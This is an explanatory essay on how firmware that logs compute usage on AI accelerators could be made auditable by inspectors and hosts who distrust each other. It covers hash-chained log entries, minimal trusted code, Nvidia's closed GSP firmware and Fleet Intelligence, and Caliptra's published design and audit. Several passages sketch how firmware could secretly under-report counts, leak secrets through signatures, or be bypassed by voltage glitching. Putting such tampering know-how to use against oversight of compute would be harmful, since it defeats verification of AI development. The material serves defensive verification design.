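# Making AI accelerator logging firmware auditable by governments and inspectors who distrust each other

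## The logging path and what each party needs to be sure of

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, the best-known kind being Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies design them, so many proposals for governing AI focus on the chips. Some would have every accelerator keep a signed record of how much computing it has done. A regulator or treaty partner could then compare these records with the chip owner's declarations, for instance that no training run exceeded an agreed size.

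Firmware would write those records. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on small processors inside a chip and handles jobs such as start-up and power. The logging firmware is the part that reads usage counters, forms log entries and has them signed. The vendor, the company that designs the accelerator, writes and signs this code. The host is the firm or state whose chips the log covers. The inspector, possibly a foreign government or an international body, reads the log and must decide whether to believe it.

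A Chinese inspector reading logs from Nvidia chips in an American data centre would be relying on an American company's code, and so would a Chinese host running the same chips next to its own models. Making the firmware auditable means giving both of them stronger evidence of what the code does than the vendor's assurances.

### One record, from counter to inspector

A hardware counter is a circuit that adds to a running total whenever a given event happens. If an accelerator performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic in AI work) every second for an hour, a counter tracking them will reach 3.6 × 10¹⁸. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists such counters among the measurements that could support claims about AI workloads. Counters can also cover patterns of memory access and traffic between chips.

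The logging firmware reads the counter and builds an entry. To tie each entry to the one before, it uses a digest: a short fingerprint of some data, computed with a cryptographic hash function, that changes if any bit of the data changes. Entry number i holds its own index, the counter value c, and the digest d of the previous entry:

Eᵢ = (i, cᵢ, dᵢ₋₁), where dᵢ₋₁ = H(Eᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function, and the first entry carries a fixed starting value in place of a digest. The chip then signs Eᵢ with a private key that should never leave it. The host forwards the entry and its signature to the inspector, who holds the matching public key. The inspector checks the signature, recomputes the digest of the previous entry and looks for gaps in the numbering. Subtracting cᵢ₋₁ from cᵢ gives the usage between the two entries.

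This structure protects the record against the host quite well. If the host alters entry 40, the digest inside entry 41 no longer matches, and the host cannot sign a new entry 41 without the key. If the host deletes an entry, it leaves a gap in the index numbers. The host could still withhold the newest entries, because entry 40 contains nothing that shows whether entry 41 exists yet. The inspector therefore needs a reporting schedule, or can send a fresh random number that the chip must include in its next entry. The chip also has to keep the index and the latest digest in memory that survives a power cut, or the host could restart the log from zero by cutting the power.

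But inspectors can't use the chain to check whether cᵢ was correct when the firmware wrote it. If the firmware writes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ instead of 3.6 × 10¹⁸, the signature still verifies and every digest still matches.

Trust in the entry also depends on the key and on how the chip started the firmware. The inspector believes that the public key belongs to a real accelerator because the vendor has issued a certificate for it, but a vendor that kept a copy of the private key could write a whole false log without touching the chip. When the chip powers on, it starts from a root of trust, a small hardware block and its first code, where checks on all later code begin. (Caliptra is an open design for such a block.) That first code sits in ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. It checks the vendor's signature on the firmware and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid, an arrangement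 known as Secure Boot. Some chips also refuse any firmware with a version number below a stored minimum.

Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes bypass Secure Boot by disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check, so that unsigned code passes. Even when the check works, it shows only that the vendor approved the code. That is enough for an inspector who already trusts the vendor, but almost worthless to one who doesn't.

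A log entry is believable only if the counter, the processor that runs the firmware, the firmware, the ROM, the signing circuit and the key store all behave correctly. Together, these components make up the trusted computing base (TCB).

### Opposite fears about the same code

The inspector fears that the firmware will under-report for a favoured party. It could count correctly in every chip that a foreign laboratory gets to test, but halve the count in chips whose serial numbers fall within a certain range, after a certain date, or whenever the host's software writes an unusual value to an unused register. The vendor might do this because its government asked, or the under-reporting might come from what looks like an ordinary programming mistake that a friendly host knows about.

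The host, by contrast, fears that the firmware does too much. Accelerators already contain processors with very wide access. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open processor architecture. According to those reports, some of the cores power a system processor that can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Code running on that processor could read a host's model weights.

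The firmware would not need its own network connection to leak secrets, since the host has already agreed to forward its log messages. Frequent counter readings reveal details of the workload, such as when a training run stalls or how long each step takes. The host can limit this by insisting on one plain, readable entry an hour instead of one every millisecond. Leaks through the signature are harder to prevent. Many signature schemes use a new random number each time, and firmware that chooses the number can hide a few secret bits in it while keeping the signature valid. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this kind of hidden channel in 1983. A scheme that allows exactly one valid signature per message closes it, although the timing of the messages could still carry information.

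Firmware that takes part in start-up can also prevent an accelerator from starting. If only the vendor can sign updates, and the vendor's government can give it orders, that government may be able to switch off a foreign data centre.

The obvious ways to address one fear tend to make the other worse. An inspector would like the logging firmware to collect a lot of data, report often and resist interference from the host, while the host would prefer that it collect little and report rarely. Sealing the code off from the host protects the count but also prevents the host from finding out what the code does. Nuclear inspectors have long had a similar problem with their measuring equipment. Both parties could, at least in principle, accept the firmware if they knew exactly what it does and had good evidence that nothing else is running.

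### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

Both fears have arisen in practice. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks (concealed means of access or control) in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fit within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

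Nvidia denied the allegation. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never contain them, because hackers and hostile states would find and use them too. That is a reasonable argument about what a careful company should do, but it gave the Chinese regulator nothing to check. Accelerator designs are mostly proprietary, so Nvidia had no practical way to prove that its chips lacked these features, and the regulator lost nothing by remaining suspicious.

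By then the lawmakers' calls had become a bill, the Chip Security Act, which reached the House of Representatives in May 2025. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill would have the Department of Commerce establish "chip security mechanisms" for advanced chips sold abroad, to keep smugglers from diverting them. An earlier text from the House Select Committee on China defined such a mechanism as one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The Act deals with where a chip is and contains little about what it computes. Still, a chip that automatically reports its location needs many of the same parts as one that reports its usage: trusted code, a key, and a route for messages out of the host's building. A host that objects to location reporting will probably object to usage reporting too.

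The House committee approved the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate would add it and two other bills on chip exports to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

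Scott agreed shortly before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has also begun requiring some cloud customers abroad to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether vendors can build what the Act calls for, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. The bill as drafted would let Commerce choose among facility inspections, written assurances from companies, and signals that a chip sends to show its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested,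 and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's people told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. This rests on Foster's account alone, because they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's questions.

If Foster is right, Reber's denial could still be true, since a company may be able to add a function without having done so. But Foster's account is unlikely to reassure a foreign host. A vendor that can add location reporting on request can presumably add other functions too, and the host would have no way to tell.

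### What the FlexHEG proposals require

The most developed proposal comes from a three-part study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), argues that states could limit risky AI development if each could verify what the others were doing, and that a neutral third party could do the verifying without spreading anyone's secrets. No third party exists that all the major powers would trust with that job, so the paper proposes having a device do it.

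The device's guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The guarantee processor can use the measurements to check locally whether a claim holds, such as that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, and sign a certificate that reveals only that. This protects the host's secrets better than a raw log, but inspectors have to trust the code that does the calculations on the chip as well as the readings. With a raw log, they could do the calculations themselves.

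FlexHEGs can do more than report. Petrie and colleagues describe optional settings under which the guarantee processor blocks computation that breaks a rule, or stops the chip unless the host installs a firmware update every three months or so. The enclosure could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses when it detects tampering. Control over the rules could rest with the chip's owner alone, with a quorum of states, or somewhere in between. The design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Even so, the optional settings give a host reason for its second fear. How serious that risk is depends on who can sign the updates and whether the firmware has any other way to stop the chip.

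That is largely why the proposals require open designs. Petrie and Aarne set out 25 requirements, including one that rules out backdoors for surveillance or control, which worry the host, and one that rules out deliberate security flaws that would let insiders escape the guarantees, which worry the inspector. They also require that third parties be able to verify that the system works as expected. Without that, the other two requirements would be promises like those Nvidia made about the H20. The device can stand in for a trusted third party only if the parties' trust in it rests on what they can examine for themselves.

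Vendors are unlikely to publish the full design of a leading accelerator, but a separate guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler, and its designers can publish its design without giving away trade secrets. To make hidden changes harder, Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips, or having processors from three manufacturers run the same instructions and vote on the result. They concede that extra processors may give a single compromised processor more opportunity to sabotage the accelerator.

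Firmware changes to existing accelerators are among the fastest routes to logging, but they need the vendor's help, and outsiders may find it harder to verify code on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated one. New hardware built into the accelerator would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old in frontier AI. A manufacturer that started when their study appeared, in April 2025, would reach that point around the end of 2028 at best, which is later than their 2027 target for large-scale deployment.

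### Four claims inside the word "auditable"

An inspector should believe a log entry only if four separate claims hold. People often use "auditable" more loosely, to mean that the source code has been published.

1. The source code does what its authors state, and nothing else.
2. The binary, the machine code that goes onto the chip, comes from that source.
3. The chip in the data centre runs that binary.
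4. The silicon executes the binary faithfully, and the counters and signing circuits work as described.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, reviewers can read the source code or prove properties of it. Anyone can test the second if the vendor offers a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who repeats the build with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. For the third, a chip can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement of the digests of the code it has loaded. The inspector compares these with reference values, the digests that the approved firmware should have. The fourth requires some form of hardware inspection.

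Someone might want the log to show only half of the 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations that the accelerator in the earlier example did. They could add a line to the source that halves the count for certain serial numbers. If reviewers miss it, the build still reproduces, the attestation still matches, and the chip runs the code as written. They could instead leave the source alone and tamper with the compiler, the program that turns source into a binary, on the vendor's build machine. They could leave both alone and load a second binary, also signed by the vendor, onto the favoured host's chips. Or all the code could be correct while the counter circuit skips every other operation. In each case the inspector receives the same entry, 1.8 × 10¹⁸ with a valid signature, and three of the four claims are true.

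Outside evidence can expose some false counts. Petrie and Aarne note that power consumption is hard to falsify without physical changes, so an inspector with an independent meter might well notice an accelerator that drew full power while its log showed half the work. A meter would be much less useful for detecting a discrepancy of a few per cent, and it would not help the host detect leaks. The source of a leak can be hidden in the same four places as that of a false count: the source code, the build, the loaded binary or the circuit.

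## Keeping the trusted code small

An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden trigger in the logging firmware has to read all of the trusted code, because any line could falsify the count. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) similarly note that in the protected computing environments they use to test AI models, a vulnerability in any layer of the trusted software, from the firmware up to the application, could undo the protection of the whole environment.

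If a careful reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, a 3,000-line logger would take 30 hours, so two governments and an independent laboratory could each read all of it, and again after every update. Three million lines would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 years for one person working full time. The difference in effort is even larger than this because reviewers also have to work out how the parts of a program affect one another, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten modules to 499,500 with a thousand. Large programs also contain many innocent mistakes, which makes it easier to pass off a planted one as an accident. Formal verification is also far more practical for small programs.

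### Cutting the logger down

The logger should run on its own small processor, with memory that no other firmware on the chip can write to. If it shares a processor with power management, an attacker can use any memory-overwriting bug in the power management code to tamper with the log. Adding a core is a small change to a chip that may already contain dozens.

The next step is to give the logger's inputs and outputs a fixed format. Messages of varying length and structure need a parser, code that works out what each part of a message means. Parsers are a common source of security holes because the attacker chooses the input. A logger doesn't need a parser if it accepts only one kind of message, always of the same length, such as a 32-byte random number from the inspector. The logger copies that number into the log entry and does nothing else with it. Each entry then contains the 32-byte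 number, an 8-byte index, a 16-byte count and the 32-byte previous digest, for a total of 88 bytes plus a signature.

The logger doesn't need a network stack (the code that handles internet connections) either, because it can leave each signed entry in a fixed place in memory for the host's software to collect. It can also run without an operating system, because it only waits for a request, writes the next entry, and repeats. Untrusted code can store and transport the entries, since altering a signed entry invalidates its signature.

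A fixed format also helps the host prevent leaks. The host can predict the index, recompute the digest, and recognise the random number it delivered, so only the count and the signature are new to it. Suppose the accelerator can do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the logger rounds to units of 10¹⁵. An hourly count can then take 7,201 values, which is less than 13 bits of information. Even if the firmware used every bit of the count to send out secrets, one chip would leak about 14 kilobytes a year, which is far too slow for model weights, and the host would probably notice that the counts were nonsense. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into a day's entries, so the logger should also be unable to read anything on the chip except the counter.

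The table shows one such partition. In it, "falsify" means getting a wrong count signed, "suppress" means keeping an entry from the inspector, and "leak" means passing the host's secrets to someone else.

| Component | Falsify? | Suppress? | Leak? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter circuit and its wires to the logger | Yes, by skipping operations | No | A few bits, through the count | Inside |
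| Logger's processor, ROM and code | Yes | Yes | Whatever it can read | Inside |
| Signing circuit and key | Yes, by signing a forged entry | Yes | Through the signature, if more than one would be valid | Inside |
| Memory for the index and last digest | Yes, if someone can wind it back and have a second version of an entry signed | Yes | No | Inside |
| Update loader and debugging port | Yes, by replacing the logger's code | Yes | Yes | Inside, or left out of the chip |
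| Timer that requests hourly entries | No | Yes, by not firing | Slightly, through timing | Outside |
| Main chip firmware (start-up, power, scheduling) | Not if it cannot write to the counter or the logger | Yes, by cutting the logger's power | Yes, but by routes other than the log | Outside |
| Host's driver | No | Yes | Yes, but by routes other than the log | Outside |
| Disks and network | No | Yes | Only the entries | Outside |

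The trusted code has to include anything that can falsify a count. Components that can only suppress entries can stay outside it, because the inspector will see that an entry is missing and can ask why. Leaks by the main firmware are a problem for the host whether or not there is a log.

Suppressing an entry is harmless only if the missing work appears in a later one. It usually does, because the counter keeps a running total and the next entry covers everything since the last. But at 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 64-bit counter returns to zero after about five hours, which is why the entry above has 16 bytes for the count. Power cuts are a worse problem. If the running total is lost when the power goes off, a host could cut the power at the 59th minute of every hour and report almost nothing. The logger therefore needs either enough stored energy to save a final total or a count of restarts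 in each entry, so that the inspector can see how often the power is cut.

### A true signature on a false count

The partition can leave the main firmware outside the trusted code only if that firmware cannot write to the counter, which is hard to ensure on existing chips. The example has a single counter, but a large GPU spreads its arithmetic over more than a hundred processing blocks. Something has to choose which events to count in each block, collect the readings and add them up. If the vendor's main firmware does that, the logger receives only the total and cannot check it.

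The main firmware could then halve the count before handing it over, and the logger would sign the false number. The entry would be false even if reviewers had read every line of the logger and mathematicians had proved it free of errors. The designers would have drawn the boundary of the TCB around the logger, although the truth of the entry also depended on millions of bytes of code outside it. Caliptra doesn't solve this problem. It was deliberately limited to a few jobs, such as identifying the firmware that a chip loads, and knowing which firmware is running does not show that its numbers are right.

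Today's monitoring software adds another step, because the number of operations has to be estimated. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists what one of the company's monitoring tools gathers, includes no total of operations performed. The closest measure is the share of time that the tensor cores, which do matrix arithmetic, are busy. If a chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and its tensor cores are busy 50% of the time over one hour, a rough estimate is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Any software layer that changed the reported share from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve the estimate.

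The direct way to stop the logger from depending on the main firmware for its counts is to wire the counters straight to the logger and fix in silicon which events they count, but that requires a new chip. The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG design avoids some of this dependence by monitoring the data and instructions that enter and leave the accelerator, though it would have to infer the amount of arithmetic from them. A logger that a vendor adds to existing chips through a firmware update will probably still depend on the main firmware.

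### What Nvidia publishes

Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's core and controls the GPU. Blackwell and later GPUs work only with these open modules, according to Nvidia's driver documentation. On Hopper, the previous generation, customers can choose between open and closed versions.

Nvidia explains that the open modules need the GPU system processor (GSP), a management processor inside the GPU that first appeared in the Turing generation. According to Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver used to do on the computer's main processor. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver as binary files. When Nvidia first released the modules, the Linux developer Hector Martin pointed out that most of the kernel driver had moved into closed firmware,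 as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware*.

The published sizes fit Martin's account. According to the personal site threedots.ovh, the main compiled file is 44 MB in the closed kernel driver and 6.3 MB in its open counterpart. Not all of the difference is code that moved to the GSP, because the closed file also contains firmware for other small processors on the chip. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported 62 MB of GSP firmware for three generations of consumer cards, the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. That total covers several chip families and includes data as well as code, and data-centre chips may differ. But even if only a tenth of the 62 MB were distinct four-byte instructions, a reviewer would have to check about 1.5 million instructions without the source code.

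Other closed code runs before the GSP firmware does. The vBIOS is a set of images stored on the card. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS*, start-up code on the GPU reads these images to start the processors for power, security and system management before the driver loads. According to the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, one program in the vBIOS verifies other firmware after a reset and loads it onto those processors. A ROM below it serves as the root of trust. Developers of an open Linux driver needed to know how to start the GPU, so they documented the steps and file formats in these pages. This is useful to an auditor, but the pages do not include the firmware's source code.

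Newer chips have a simpler startup sequence, which removes some code from the TCB but still loads the large GSP program. On the older Ampere generation, the driver must first run a separate loading program on a security processor, which then checks and starts the GSP firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. On newer chips, the driver sends one message to a dedicated block, the Foundation Security Processor, which authenticates a first piece of code that then loads the GSP firmware, according to the same documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

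*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing (its system for hiding a customer's data from the cloud operator), calls the GSP the GPU's control plane. The study found it unclear in places which of two security processors did a given task, but noted that this didn't affect security because both were inside the trusted boundary. That simplification is fair for a customer who trusts Nvidia, but an inspector who doesn't has to examine each processor as another closed component.

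Nvidia may not release more of its source code. Someone answering for the driver team on the company's developer forum said they were not aware of any plans to open more of its software (*Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*).

### The Fleet Intelligence agent

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. An agent, a small program on each of the customer's machines, sends readings on chip use to a dashboard that Nvidia runs. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves, and repeated its denial of kill switches and backdoors. When the service became generally available in 2026, Nvidia released the agent as open source "for auditability".

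The release is useful to a host that fears leaks. Anyone can download and compile the code by following Nvidia's *Development* guide. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change the machine's settings, and a customer can check this in the source code. A customer can also write sample output to a local file to see exactly what the agent would send.

The agent sends each machine's host name, public and private internet addresses, and network hardware addresses, along with the serial number and vBIOS version of each GPU. It also sends regular readings of power, energy, memory use, traffic between GPUs and tensor-core activity. Nvidia lists separate figures for half-precision arithmetic, which is common in training, and for integer arithmetic, which it associates with running compressed models. These readings reveal much more than one rounded count an hour, and someone who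 had them could probably tell when a company was training a model and when it was serving one to customers.

An inspector gains much less from the source code, because the agent does not read the hardware itself. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, readings pass from the GPU through the driver to a management library, then to a program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), and finally to the agent. The management library has always been closed source, according to a comment on the Linux news site LWN (cypherpunks2, 2025, *Open Source?*). Nvidia lists DCGM among its open-source tools, but the package that the agent needs is named "datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary", according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*. If any of these layers, or the GSP firmware below them, halved a reading, the agent would pass on the false number, and an auditor could read all of the agent's code without finding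 anything wrong.

The host can also interfere, because the agent runs on the host's computers and the host chooses its settings. An example configuration from Nvidia switches off a group of performance counters and collects the remaining data every two minutes. A dishonest host could also compile an altered agent. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, Nvidia's remote attestation service can check signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, but Nvidia does not say that the GPU signs the usage readings. On Hopper, Fleet Intelligence runs without attestation. These weaknesses matter little in a tool that helps customers find faulty chips, but an inspector would need stronger protection against the host.

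Nvidia then began requiring the service for some customers. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers there had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The stated purpose was to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

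Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no consequence for operators that refuse. The announcement also did not specify whether BIS would receive data outside audits. Without a total for all installed chips, nobody can work out what share the 100,000 represent.

Some companies will install the agent because they need the chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American computer supplier with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval to buy GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). So wide adoption would not show that foreign hosts trust the software. By auditing every line in early 2026, a host would have learned what the agent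 sent, but not that Nvidia would make it compulsory for foreign neoclouds within the year, or which authorities would come to rely on the data.

### Whether the same firmware for everyone is enough

Trask and colleagues offer a reason to tolerate closed firmware. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions without showing the questions to Google or the model's weights to the evaluators. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware, on a cloud machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU.

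Trask and colleagues' design would let outsiders rebuild most of the enclave's software from public source. The lowest layers of the main processor, its microcode and the firmware of its security processor, remain closed. They accept this partly because they see no alternative, since the same vendor's key signs the attestation anyway. They add that the firmware is "identical for every user of the hardware", so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one customer. A customer can also reject old firmware versions, because the version number is bound into the key that signs the attestation.

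This argument is sound when applied to cloud operators, since an operator without the vendor's signing key can't install special firmware beneath one customer's enclave. Using the same firmware for every customer also restrains the vendor a little, because any customer might find a backdoor in it. But the paper's stated guarantees hold only if the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer do not collude.

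An inspector cannot assume that firmware treats every chip alike, because identical code can behave differently on different chips. Firmware could halve the count for certain serial numbers, or wait for a message signed with a secret key before misreporting, and its digest would still be the same on every chip. The signed message is a particular problem because a government could order this kind of firmware without exposing its own companies to foreign spies, who would not have the key. A vendor can also sign a second version for a favoured host, although inspectors could catch this if they could compare the digests from every chip.

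The argument gets weaker still when the vendor's own government is a party to the agreement. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Scott told Jensen Huang that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The remark was about smuggling and export law, not about altering Nvidia's firmware, but a Chinese inspector would still have to weigh it. The inspector would also see that on 30 November Nvidia announced a national-security team, reporting to the chief executive, to work with the American intelligence community. The Fleet Intelligence agent is the same program everywhere, but the new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States.

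A Chinese inspector would most want to rule out collusion between an American vendor and an American host at their government's request. Shared code helps with this only if the inspector can confirm that it is the same and can also search it for triggers. Reviewers could do that with a 3,000-line logger if they had its source and its counts came straight from the hardware. They would have much less chance with tens of megabytes of closed binary. An American inspector reading logs from Huawei's accelerators would have the same difficulty with Huawei's firmware.

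## Publishing the design: Caliptra and its record

Caliptra is the best available test of what publishing source code achieves, because rival chip companies designed this root of trust for shared use and have published its circuit design as well as its code. It goes inside data-centre chips, including processors, accelerators and storage drives. In a logging system, it could support the counter with tasks such as checking firmware before it runs, guarding the chip's secret keys and signing attestations.

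AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, according to Bryankel's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, hosts it.

### What the companies released

Anyone can download the specification, the circuit design and the firmware. The circuit design is register-transfer level (RTL) source code, from which engineers produce the physical layout. The companies intend chip makers to use the RTL and firmware without modification, according to the version 2.1 specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. They also publish their test programs and a measure of how much of the design the tests exercise, according to Bryankel.

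The firmware runs in three stages. The ROM checks and starts a short program called the first mutable code, the earliest part a chip maker can update. That program hands over to the runtime firmware, which stays running and answers requests from the rest of the chip. The runtime accepts more than 100 commands, according to MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues' *MJOLNIR* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that searches root-of-trust code for flaws.

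Caliptra 1.0, from February 2024, could identify a chip and attest to its firmware. According to the CHIPS Alliance slides *Caliptra*, version 2.0 followed in April 2025. It added a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), that runs each chip maker's own security firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL for version 2.1 on 15 October 2025, with new functions for managing the keys of encrypted storage drives.

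MacDonald and colleagues count about 37,000 lines in the core firmware of Caliptra 2.1. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 370 hours, or a little over nine working weeks. A 3,000-line logger would take 30 hours, but the longer review is still well within a government's means.

### What each chip maker keeps

A chip maker must add a lot to Caliptra before it can go into a chip. The specification leaves out the physical layout, the analogue circuits, physical protection against tampering, and the testing and set-up of finished chips. The project's slides also place the memories, the fuses and the source of random noise outside the shared core. The vendor designs the rest of the accelerator, which is nearly all of the chip. Bryankel puts the full Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. At the usual four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, not counting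 memory, compared with 208 billion in Nvidia's Blackwell.

The fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer sets once, matter most to an inspector. They hold the secret from which Caliptra derives the chip's private keys. According to the CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification, the circuitry around Caliptra writes the fuse values into Caliptra each time the chip starts. The project's threat model includes a dishonest factory that plants secrets of its own choosing. Caliptra defends against this by storing the secret scrambled with a key built into the circuit.

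That stops someone who has only the scrambled values, but a vendor that also knew the key could work out a chip's private keys. The specification excludes the security of the factory process from its scope, so a reader of the published design can't rule this out.

The chip maker also holds the keys that sign the chip's firmware. Caliptra can require the owner's signature as well, so a host that owns the chips can refuse an update but cannot install its own without the maker's signature.

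### Four American companies in charge

Anyone may contribute code, attend the project's meetings or build Caliptra into a chip. But the four founding companies make up its technical committee, which settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so three of them can outvote the fourth. Foreign governments have no vote on the committee, which also decides how the project is run and who may use the Caliptra trademark.

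Commercial rivalry gives some protection, because AMD's engineers have no reason to approve code that would help Nvidia cheat. But all four companies are subject to American law, so their rivalry would do much less to reassure a Chinese inspector who feared a secret order from the US government.

The Linux Foundation has to follow American sanctions as well. In October 2024, Linux kernel maintainers removed about a dozen Russian developers from their list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Caliptra might well treat an engineer from a sanctioned Chinese company the same way, regardless of the quality of their code.

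The project also decides which of its flaws receive a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. The CVE Program, which runs the numbering system, gave the project this authority and lists its location as the USA. Large software projects often number their own flaws, but this means the founding companies can know about a flaw well before a foreign inspector does. The project reserved CVE-2026-5818 on 8 April 2026 and published the record on 23 June, 11 weeks later.

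A foreign government can still read the code, and American approval doesn't make a backdoor in published source any harder to find. The licence even lets a government copy the whole design and maintain its own version, though Nvidia would have no obligation to put that version in its chips. Governance matters mainly after a review, when it affects which changes the project accepts and how soon outsiders learn of a mistake.

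### The audit of version 0.9

In August and September 2023, Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine an early version of Caliptra, 0.9, under OCP SAFE, an industry scheme for reviewing firmware (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023). Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, *Caliptra Security Assessment*, 2023).

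They reported 26 findings, rating 2 high, 5 medium, 6 low and 13 informational. Either of the high-risk flaws would have mattered a great deal to an inspector. One could cause an attestation to arrive with a certificate for a key other than the one that signed it. The other, in the ROM, could let a chip verify a clean firmware image and then run a malicious one.

The Caliptra team made fixes quickly. NCC Group retested them in October and found one more problem, which the team also fixed. The summary describes every finding as fixed, but the table of findings marks one informational item "Risk Accepted", meaning the team chose not to fix it.

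The auditors praised the choice of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many memory-handling errors. They found only one memory-corruption flaw, with a low impact. But Rust lets a programmer suspend some of these checks inside a block marked "unsafe", which firmware often has to do to reach hardware registers. Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many to review in the 30 days available. The auditors concentrated on the ones that an outsider's input could reach, and found that most used fixed or tightly limited values. That was a sensible way to search for accidental errors, but somebody hiding a deliberate flaw might choose one of the blocks the auditors skipped.

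Kisliakov and colleagues also could not see the current draft of a specification that part of Caliptra follows. The specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, and only its members had access to the draft, so the auditors had to compare the published code with an outdated version.

The audit did not cover the hardware, apart from a brief look at the circuits for one kind of signature. Version 0.9 also predates the MCU and the other additions in version 2.0, so the audit is now mostly of historical interest, though its point about how Caliptra receives its firmware still matters.

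### Who loads the firmware

A root of trust should run first, so it can take the digest of each later piece of code before that code can interfere. In version 0.9, Caliptra's ROM couldn't fetch the rest of its firmware from storage. Another processor on the chip had to start, read the firmware and pass it to Caliptra, which checked the signature and ran it.

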